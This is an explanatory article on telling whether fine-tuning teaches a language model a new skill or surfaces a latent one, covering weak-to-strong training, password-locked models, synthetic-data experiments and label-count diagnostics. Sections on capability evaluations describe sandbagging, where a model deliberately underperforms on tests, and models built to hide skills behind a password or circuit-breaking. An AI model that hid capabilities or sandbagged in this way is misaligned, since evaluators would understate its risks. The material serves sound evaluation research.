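# How to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model something or surfaced what it already knew

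## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning surfaced a skill rather than taught it?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training the model. Pretraining comes first and is by far the larger part of training. In this stage, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This produces the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, chosen for a purpose such as answering medical questions or writing code.

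Models usually get better at the chosen task after fine-tuning. The training may have added a skill or fact that the base model lacked, which researchers call teaching, or sometimes capability creation. Or it may have brought out a skill that the base model already had, which is elicitation. A capability that a model has but doesn't show under ordinary prompting is a latent capability.

Translation offers a fairly clean example of each. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it tested the model without fine-tuning, varying only the prompt. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task. A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, and *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces one with three English–French pairs followed by "cheese" for the model to translate. On French-to-English translation, adding examples raised a mid-sized GPT-3's score from 15.5 with none to 31.6 with one and 36.4 with 64. These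 are BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the words and short phrases overlap with a human translation.

One sentence pair is not enough to teach anyone French. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the example in a translation prompt mostly showed GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use, and they tested this by removing the examples. A prompt with no examples, which said only that a masterful French translator was about to translate the phrase, scored 26.5, while their own rerun of OpenAI's ten-example prompt scored 25.1. With a different bare prompt, adding one example lowered the score from 23.5 to 18.0, because GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, since they tried only one language pair and their rerun of OpenAI's one-example prompt scored 21.8 where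 OpenAI had reported 31.6. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if GPT-3 was learning French from the examples.

In *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NLLB-200 on Limbum, a language of Cameroon. NLLB-200 is a translation model pretrained on 200 languages, and Limbum was not one of them. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.66 on Limbum-to-English translation, which is effectively zero. Fine-tuning on 707 sentence pairs raised the score to 4.03, 1,768 pairs to 14.27, and the full 7,070 to 29.88. Most of the pairs were New Testament verses and the rest were dictionary entries. When the researchers left the dictionary entries out of the training, the score on dictionary items fell by ten points on a measure of character overlap, while the score on Bible verses hardly changed. The model had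 little everyday vocabulary beyond what its training pairs supplied.

That is about as clear a case of teaching as one finds, but fine-tuning didn't teach the model everything it needed. A small model trained from scratch on the same 7,070 pairs scored only 1.32. Nearly all of the final score therefore depended on what NLLB-200 had learned in pretraining, presumably English and related languages such as Swahili.

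Whether a model was prompted or fine-tuned doesn't settle whether it was taught something new. A prompt can carry new information. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) points to earlier work in which models translated an unfamiliar language with a grammar book in the prompt. Fine-tuning sometimes only surfaces a skill the model already had, as the single French example did.

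### Why the scores before and after don't settle it

Two forms of fine-tuning come up often in this debate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model write its own answers, checks them automatically, and makes the ones that pass more likely. The usual measure of progress is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on questions kept out of training. A finer measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 when that probability is one half, 2 when it is one quarter, and close to 0 when it is nearly 1.

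Suppose two base models both score 5% on an arithmetic test, and the same fine-tuning raises both to 90%. Before fine-tuning, one model could not add, while the other could but tended to answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "a simple addition problem", which is true but earns no marks. That answer comes from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the observation that a latent capability and an absent one may look the same in everything the base model does on the test. The paper also notes that accuracy and loss improve whether training surfaces a skill or teaches it.

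Researchers can deliberately build a model that has a skill but appears to lack it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to give a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password (by default, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!").

The size of the gain doesn't help either. Much reinforcement learning penalises the model for drifting away from the base model, and for that setting Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write down what the ideal result of training would be:

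q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, β is 0.1, and the base model answers correctly once in a thousand tries. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model answers correctly about 96% of the time. Training has only reweighted answers that the base model already gave occasionally, though on a benchmark the improvement would look like a new skill.

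You can't tell from the training method whether fine-tuning taught a skill or surfaced it. Li and Liu think the common description of SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can pass on behaviour that the base model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the base model could already do. They ask instead whether the base model could in practice have produced the behaviour with a limited amount of sampling and search.

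### The weak-to-strong experiments

Work at OpenAI made this question pressing for fine-tuning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how people could train models more capable than themselves, since they would mislabel things the model could get right. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human trainers, fine-tuning it on correct labels and then having it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, from the GPT-4 family, on those labels, including the mistakes.

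If training always meant teaching, training a strong model on weak labels should work badly, because the labels can't teach it what the labeler doesn't know. Burns and colleagues hoped the labels would only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows". A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked.

To measure how far this worked, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling, and computed the performance gap recovered:

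PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0% means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. Across 22 language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several replies people will prefer, it was usually about 10%.

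The language results are decent evidence of elicitation. The large model correctly answered some questions that its supervisor had got wrong, so those answers were not in the labels. Averaging away noise in the labels is a less likely explanation, because it works best when errors are random, and a weak model's errors follow patterns. Larger students also copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. We would expect this if they were relying on knowledge they already had.

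The PGR's weak spot is its ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". That description assumes that fine-tuning on correct labels teaches the model nothing. The assumption is probably close to true for language tasks, since the largest models, with five solved examples in the prompt and no change to their weights, came close to fine-tuned accuracy on many of the seven tasks in that comparison. But the PGR can't show that a gain was elicitation, because its formula already assumes so.

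The result may not generalize to other skills. Burns and colleagues warn that the pretraining text probably contained many of these tasks in some form, such as science questions on web forums, which would make the skills unusually easy to bring out. As a partial check, they used labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier, to train image models whose pretraining had involved no labels. Those models still did considerably better than AlexNet.

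### Why evaluators need to know

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, to judge whether it is safe to release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines such an evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on some measure of danger, meaning a score the model won't exceed in actual use. A latent capability makes that bound too low. The model scores low in the test, the developer releases it, and then somebody finds the prompt or fine-tuning set that brings the capability out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) notes that this has happened numerous times, sometimes long after a model's release.

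The natural response is for evaluators to fine-tune the model themselves before they test it. If the score then jumps, they have to work out whether the training uncovered a danger or created it. Redwood Research gives the example of a test for whether a model can misbehave when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small, very old model, could probably learn to do this from direct training, so a pass after such training is weak evidence that the danger was there before. Evaluators can make the training tasks less like the test tasks, so that training removes reluctance without teaching the model to pass the test. But a model that deliberately underperforms (researchers call this sandbagging) might then do so only on the test tasks, where the training wouldn't correct it. It's hard to see how any degree of overlap between the training and test tasks could avoid both problems.

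The distinction affects how hard a capability is to obtain. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study of the difference between elicitation and teaching, reports that when a capability is latent, a single training example is sometimes enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance, and that teaching takes orders of magnitude more information. Almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can therefore bring out a dangerous skill that is latent, while adding an absent one requires somebody to supply the missing knowledge.

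The main difficulty in teaching a model a new skill is getting good data, rather than computing power. Ntohsi and colleagues taught NLLB-200 Limbum on one rented graphics processor, but they needed a translated New Testament and a dictionary, both produced by people who knew the language. If good data for a dangerous task is already available, a model's lack of that capability may offer less protection than the word "absent" suggests.

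### What can be latent, and how researchers test for it

A fact is a single piece of information, such as the meaning of a Limbum word. A model that never saw the word in training can guess its meaning but usually can't work it out, so whether it knew the fact before fine-tuning usually has a clear answer. A skill, such as translating or multiplying, is a way of handling new cases, and it has parts. A base model may have some of the parts and lack others, as NLLB-200 did with Limbum, and then there is no clear yes or no answer to whether it already had the skill.

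A disposition is a tendency to behave in some way, such as refusing certain requests or flattering the user. Models usually have the ability to behave that way. Nearly any large model can write a flattering sentence, for example, so the disposition is a matter of how readily it does so, and when. Redwood Research draws a similar distinction between skills and "propensities" but concedes that the line is hard to draw precisely. One reason is that a disposition can hide a skill. A password-locked model has the skill but has been trained to withhold it, so fine-tuning that seems to bring out the skill may really be removing the tendency to withhold it.

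Researchers have proposed several diagnostics, measurements that might classify a gain as elicitation or teaching. Some rely on the intuition that eliciting a skill should take less training than teaching it. Others look for the skill directly in the base model, sometimes in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text.

- Counting labels: a gain that needs only a handful of labelled examples suggests elicitation.
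- Counting bits: the same goes for a large gain during which the model absorbs little generalisable information from its labels, a quantity known as excess description length.
- Counting trainable parameters: if changing very few weights is enough, the skill was probably there, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.
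- Repeated sampling: researchers draw many answers from the base model and treat a correct one among them as a sign that the behaviour was already within reach.
- Probing: a small classifier that can read the right answer from the base model's frozen activations suggests that the information was present, whatever the model wrote.
- Comparing internals: elicitation should leave the base model's machinery largely in place and change when the model uses it.
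- Learning speed: a model should pick up what it already half knows faster than what is new to it.
- Bad labels: if accuracy rises even though the training labels are wrong, the labels can't have been the source of the right answers.
- Breadth: when training on a narrow task shifts behaviour across many unrelated ones, some researchers infer that it triggered a disposition the model already had.

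## What do experiments show when researchers control what the model could know?

To check whether a diagnostic works, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Ordinary models don't provide such cases, because nobody knows in enough detail what their pretraining text contained or what they learned from it. Researchers can instead hide a skill that a model definitely has, so that if fine-tuning brings it back, they know the skill was elicited rather than taught. Or they can train a small model from scratch on text they wrote themselves, so that they know what it could have learned before fine-tuning.

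### Hiding a skill on purpose

Password-locked models, which give their best answers only when the prompt contains a password, are the main example of the first approach. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues usually took the weak answers from Pythia-1B, a small model they had first fine-tuned to make a real attempt at the task. They then tried to recover the skill by fine-tuning without the password. The locked model's score with the password was a better ceiling than the one in the weak-to-strong experiments, because it involved no further training.

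Greenblatt and colleagues used four realistic tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining what is wrong with faulty code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to bring back most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a full written answer carries more information than a multiple-choice label and is harder to memorise. The model already had the skill in every case, so an evaluator who took the need for hundreds of labels as a sign of teaching would have been wrong about MMLU.

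Recovery also spread between skills. When researchers locked one model on both code and maths, demonstrations from either subject unlocked both. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, recovery spread less consistently, depending on the subject.

The method did much worse with poor demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own full ability, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

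Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden skill at code and critiques. It did worse on maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning failed to recover the skill. All of these models had the skill, so a failed attempt to elicit a skill doesn't show that the model lacks it.

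Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover by building their models with a method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the hidden ability, but activation steering (adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it runs) did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, so an evaluator who had tried only prompting and steering would have concluded that the model couldn't code.

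### Does a hidden skill resemble a natural one?

These locks are probably easier to undo than whatever hides a skill in an ordinary model. In a 2023 paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task and then tried to reverse the change by fine-tuning on another. Greenblatt and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which more fine-tuning can easily undo. If so, a lock may come off easily just because fine-tuning put it on.

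A sanity check supports this worry. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which shouldn't have helped, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any training can weaken some of these locks.

To see how much the timing of the lock mattered, the researchers trained tiny models (18 million parameters) from scratch on a toy task of applying functions to four-digit inputs. Some models learned the task before receiving the lock, while others had the lock in their training data from the start. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. This is only partly reassuring, because even in those models a simple password rule controlled the skill, whereas a skill in a real model might be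 hidden for messier reasons that depend on the context.

The hidden skills were also probably easier to elicit than skills picked up incidentally during pretraining, because the researchers had trained the strong model specifically to do well on the task before locking. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that ordinary elicitation failures may take many more examples to fix. Success with one demonstration is therefore probably close to a best case for elicitation and a poor threshold for real models.

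Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a skill in a small image generator that was hidden without anyone having hidden it. They trained the model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for small blue circles, which it had never seen. For a while it drew something closer to one of the classes it had trained on. But well before it could respond correctly to the request, the researchers could make it draw small blue circles by altering its internal representations directly. So for a time the model had the ability, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. The researchers conjecture that generative models in general acquire capabilities this way, but their evidence comes mostly from images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this remains a conjecture for language models.

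### Facts that a model has stored but can't report

In the second approach, researchers write the pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this for facts in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and generated a six-sentence biography for each. They then pretrained GPT-2-style models on only these biographies.

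After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested them on the other half. Each person's details were independent of everyone else's, so fine-tuning could teach the model what a question looks like but not the answers about the other half. If the model answered those questions better than chance, it had to be using information from pretraining.

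With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly and still failed the questions. Average accuracy on the held-out half was 9.7%, and much of that came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. A larger model that had seen each person 1,350 times did no better. The results changed completely when the pretraining text gave the same facts in varied forms:

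| Biographies in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One per person, in five shuffled versions | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by where the model stores the fact. They trained probes on the model's activations at different points in a biography. In a model that had seen one fixed biography per person, a probe placed just before the first detail could hardly predict the person's employer. Accuracy reached nearly 100% only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, worked at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't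 supply those details. In models that had seen five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probe could predict all six details almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

This result doesn't fit a simple division into latent and absent knowledge. The first model could recite the employer in the right context, so in some sense it had the fact. But neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small update and leaves the original weights frozen, got it to answer the questions reliably. If an evaluator then trained it on further question-and-answer pairs about those facts, the training would look like teaching on most tests. I don't think the evaluator would be wrong to call it teaching, even though the facts were already in the weights.

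When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies for only a group of "celebrities", the model's accuracy also rose significantly on people who had just one biography. Whether fine-tuning can surface a fact therefore depends partly on the other text in the pretraining data.

### Skills at the edge of pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, applied the same approach to a skill. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations to solve. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct. An answer counted as correct only if its intermediate steps were also correct.

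On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning made the model's first answer more reliable but did not change pass@128, as expected from elicitation. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost never succeeded. The largest gain was 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

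A second experiment varied the setting of the stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the model saw long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in another, and few of those. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model never learned to handle it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. Presumably the model needs to get a few answers right by itself before reinforcement learning has anything to reward. Most people looking at the 1% model before reinforcement learning would have said it lacked the skill.

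### A worked example: composing two functions

Suppose a model knows two operations on strings. The first, f, collapses repeated letters, so f("ball") is "bal". The second, g, appends the string's mirror image, so g("bal") is "ballab". To compute g(f("ball")), the model has to apply f to get "bal", then apply g to get "ballab". In the other order, f(g("ball")), it first gets "ballllab" and then "balab". Besides knowing f and g, the model has to work from the inside out and keep track of the intermediate string.

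Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it has already learned. They wrote 25 string functions and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function's code and had it work out the outputs for example inputs. They then fine-tuned the model on its correct answers with the code removed from the prompts, so that it had to remember what each name meant. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups and used reinforcement learning to train the model on pairs from one group, rewarding it only for getting the final string right. They then tested it on combinations from the other group.

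More training on single functions raised accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, though the model had never trained on either. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems, which trains the model on its own correct answers, reached only 15% on pairs.

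The second stage, reinforcement learning on pairs, also changed the model's errors. Before this stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Afterward, none did, and the most common error was a slip inside a single function. The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that hadn't first learned the basic Countdown skills got no benefit.

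Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. Their experiment tightly controls what the model could know about the individual functions, but not whether it could already compose functions. Llama had almost certainly read a lot of code with nested function calls during pretraining. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 answers that each dealt with a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the second stage partly restored an ability that the first had suppressed. The transfer to Countdown fits that explanation at least as well as it fits the idea that the model learned composition from scratch.

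A smaller problem is that some of the functions do nothing to a single short word. One reverses the order of words, and another deletes anything that isn't a letter. A model can ignore these functions on such inputs and still be right, so some problems were easier than their nesting depth suggests. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the set but drops functions that duplicate another or leave most inputs unchanged, keeping 21.

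### Later attempts to start from nothing

In 2026 several groups tried to control composition itself, and they don't agree.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic with scrambled number names. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on individual problems and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five, but the model didn't improve at all. When the fine-tuning also included some chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. They say their result is in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

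These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies trained on different problems. Yuan and colleagues used pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to chains of three or more. That jump could be too big, if Zhang and colleagues are right. Repeating the Krishnamurthy experiment with two-part chains would help settle the question.

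Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, side with the sceptics. Their models wrote small programs that transform coloured grids, and before fine-tuning they solved none of the two-step tasks in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning after training on single steps left the score at 0%. Supervised fine-tuning on 250 two-step examples raised it to 33.6%, but only if the examples could not be solved in one step. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically, for instance, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in the language the models used. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training on examples with such shortcuts gave a score of 0.6%, against 18.3% for examples without them.

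The best evidence on the other side comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a model from scratch on a made-up grammar whose rules replace short strings with single letters. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. During pretraining, the model saw only single steps, one after another. The researchers then set problems too long to solve that way within a limit of 256 tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) and rewarded only correct final answers.

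The model began to skip steps, going straight from "bae" to "a". Because the researchers knew the whole grammar, they could check that these shortcuts were valid and that the model reused them on new problems. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but most were invalid. It trains the model to imitate everything in a successful answer, including mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning also discourages patterns common in failed answers.

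This is stronger evidence than the string experiment that fine-tuning taught the model something, since nobody had shown the model a shortcut. But the base model failed partly because it reached its length limit. It had already learned every step that the shortcuts combine, and with a longer limit it might have solved some of the same problems slowly. Whether a faster route to the same answer counts as a new skill depends partly on how "skill" is defined.

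### How far do the results carry over?

Parts of this work hold up in larger models. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of chains of three linked maths problems after reinforcement learning on linked pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate maths skills mastered them but still mostly failed on problems that needed two together.

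That supports the practical advice to train on composed problems. It is much weaker evidence about whether the training taught composition, because a model that already gets 40% of three-part chains right can evidently compose to some extent. With an ordinary pretrained model, researchers no longer know what the model had learned before fine-tuning, which is the information that made the synthetic experiment worth running.

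The specific numbers, such as five wordings per biography and 1% of the pretraining data, come from small models and artificial text, so they are unlikely to transfer to large models trained on real text. Real pretraining text mentions a famous person thousands of times in many different wordings, so the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li found should mostly affect obscure facts. The kinds of cases found in these experiments do transfer, such as a stored fact that fine-tuning can't reach or a latent skill that takes hundreds of labels to recover. A diagnostic that gets these cases wrong in a small model shouldn't be trusted in a large one without a special reason.

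Frontier models are the hardest to check. Pretraining one again without one skill would be extremely expensive, and removing every trace of the skill from the text would be difficult. Hiding a skill is much cheaper, so evaluators will probably rely on locked models at that scale, even though a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one.

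## Does needing only a few labelled examples show that the skill was already there?

The simplest method is to measure how many labelled examples the model needs. A researcher fine-tunes copies of the base model on, say, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 labelled examples, tests each copy on held-out questions, and plots accuracy against the number of examples. If accuracy rises steeply and flattens early, researchers usually conclude that fine-tuning surfaced a skill the model already had. A long, slow rise suggests that fine-tuning taught the skill.

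This argument depends on the often unstated premise that the labels carry too little information to specify the skill. Sixteen yes-or-no labels hold at most 16 bits, enough to pick one rule out of 65,536. If a model can answer science questions in general after fine-tuning on 16 such labels, most of that ability must have come from somewhere else, presumably pretraining.

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained models on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. A few dozen or a few hundred labels were often enough for a model to answer new questions unrelated to the training questions. Mallen and Belrose think the best explanation is that the pretrained weights already roughly encoded the right answers.

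Needing only a few labelled examples is convincing evidence that the skill was already there when the task depends on knowledge. A label on a question about photosynthesis doesn't contain the answer to a question about magnets, just as Allen-Zhu and Li's training questions about one person contained nothing about another. The evidence is less convincing when the task follows a rule. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever a sentence mentions both an animal and a number. A person who had never sorted sentences that way could work out the rule from a dozen examples, and a strong model might too, because the rule is short for anyone who already has the concepts "animal" and "number". Needing few labels therefore shows that the skill was simple given what the model already knew, not necessarily that the model already had the skill.

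### What Mallen and Belrose found

Their main question was how to spend a labelling budget. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small, unreliable model at $0.10, then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on cheap labels first and correct ones afterwards. The best way to split the money depended on the budget:

- At $64 or less, it was best to buy only cheap labels (the quantity-dominant regime).
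- At $256 to $512, a mixture worked best (the mixed regime).
- At $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only correct labels (the quality-dominant regime).

These regimes are useful to anyone paying for labels, but they are weak evidence of elicitation, because ten noisy labels can easily help more than one clean label even when a model is learning something from scratch.

In the same study, putting two solved examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same budget. Accuracy rose from 70% to 75% at about $65, but by only one point at about $4,100. It hardly mattered whether the labels in the prompt were reliable. The examples presumably helped by showing the model what the task was, which it would otherwise have had to learn from its training labels. So the number of labels a model seems to need depends partly on how researchers write the prompt.

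Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but didn't reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose rightly call this weak evidence, because they gave the Llama models a new, randomly initialised output layer while GPT-4o-mini kept its own. The Llama models therefore needed some labels just to learn to give an answer.

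### Comparing against a model that knows nothing

Several controls make a learning curve easier to interpret. Researchers can train a smaller pretrained model on the same labels, to see whether the gain depends on how much the model knew. They can shuffle the labels, so that any remaining gain must come from something other than the right answers. Or they can train the same architecture from random weights, to see how much the labels can achieve without pretraining.

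On real tasks, the random copy usually scores very badly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their best score was 67.6% starting from the pretrained weights and 1.1% starting from random ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the scores were 68.5% and 26.6%. A model that starts with no knowledge can evidently pass about a quarter of the IFEval checks, so a gain measured from zero on that test would be partly misleading.

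The control shows that the labelled examples alone didn't produce the skill, but not that the model already had it, because pretraining might only have made the skill easier to learn. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, for example, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on integer tasks, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of a task absent from pretraining, finding the number before a given number. A model pretrained on eight tasks, including finding the *next* number, reached 72%, while a randomly initialised one scored 0%. When they removed the next-number task from pretraining, the score fell to 17%, though it varied widely between runs.

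The model had never trained on the task, yet it scored 72% after 20 examples, while the control scored 0%. That result would usually be read as elicitation. A model that knows which number comes next does already have most of what it needs for the task, but in that case the curve is evidence of a related skill rather than the skill itself.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) give a mathematical counterexample in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. They study a small network whose target depends on m + 1 features of the input. The network learns m of them in pretraining and must learn the last in fine-tuning. They prove that, if the output weights update much faster than the hidden ones, the number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input, however many features the network learned before. The same number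 isn't enough for a randomly initialised network. So a network can pass the random-weights control while learning a new feature. Their networks are far simpler than language models, but the counterexample shows that the inference isn't valid in general.

The comparison also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. On permutation tasks, Meng and colleagues found that pretraining gave an advantage of 11.7 points at a low learning rate and only 3.0 at a rate 30 times higher. Fine-tuning normally uses low rates, at which a random network makes little progress, so a fair comparison needs a learning rate chosen separately for the random network.

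*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes an experiment that tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each starting point. Pretrained models still reached the same reasoning depth with roughly 53 times less computation in one model family and 117 times less in another. In one of these families, the pretrained model also had a higher estimated ceiling, at about 324 steps of lookahead compared with 120. So pretraining does give a head start, but it is still unclear whether the model already had the skill or had other abilities that made the skill easier to learn.

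### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of labelled examples to one. They applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for maths, and filled every batch with the same problem.

One of the problems is about wind pressure on a sail, which follows P = kAV³, where A is the sail's area and V the wind speed. A pressure of 4 pounds on 2 square feet at 8 miles per hour gives k = 1/256. The problem then asks what wind speed would put 32 pounds on 4 square feet. This gives V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.7, although the answer key has 12.8. The base model could usually do everything up to the cube root, and more than half of its answers were 12.7.

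Training on this problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a different single problem raised it to 73.6%, as did training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both. Scores rose in every branch of maths tested, and the training problem's own branch didn't necessarily improve most. Wang and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the base model could already reason well, since one example "provides almost no additional knowledge".

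Training on one labelled example can still involve a lot of training, however. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times per training step, for well over a thousand steps. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, by playing endless different games against itself and learning from who won, and nobody thinks the skill was latent in its random starting weights. The number of labels alone therefore doesn't settle whether a skill was already there. Teaching is a much less likely explanation for Qwen, though, because its checker could score only one problem.

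Most of the gain seems to have come from learning to give a proper answer. Before training, the model often failed to finish. Only 60% of its MATH500 responses contained an answer in the required box, and as many as 40% ended in repeated text. A second grader that ignored the box gave nearly the same scores, so the model wasn't simply leaving correct answers outside it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model just for producing a readable answer, right or wrong, its score rose to 65.4%. That rise is about four-fifths of the full gain.

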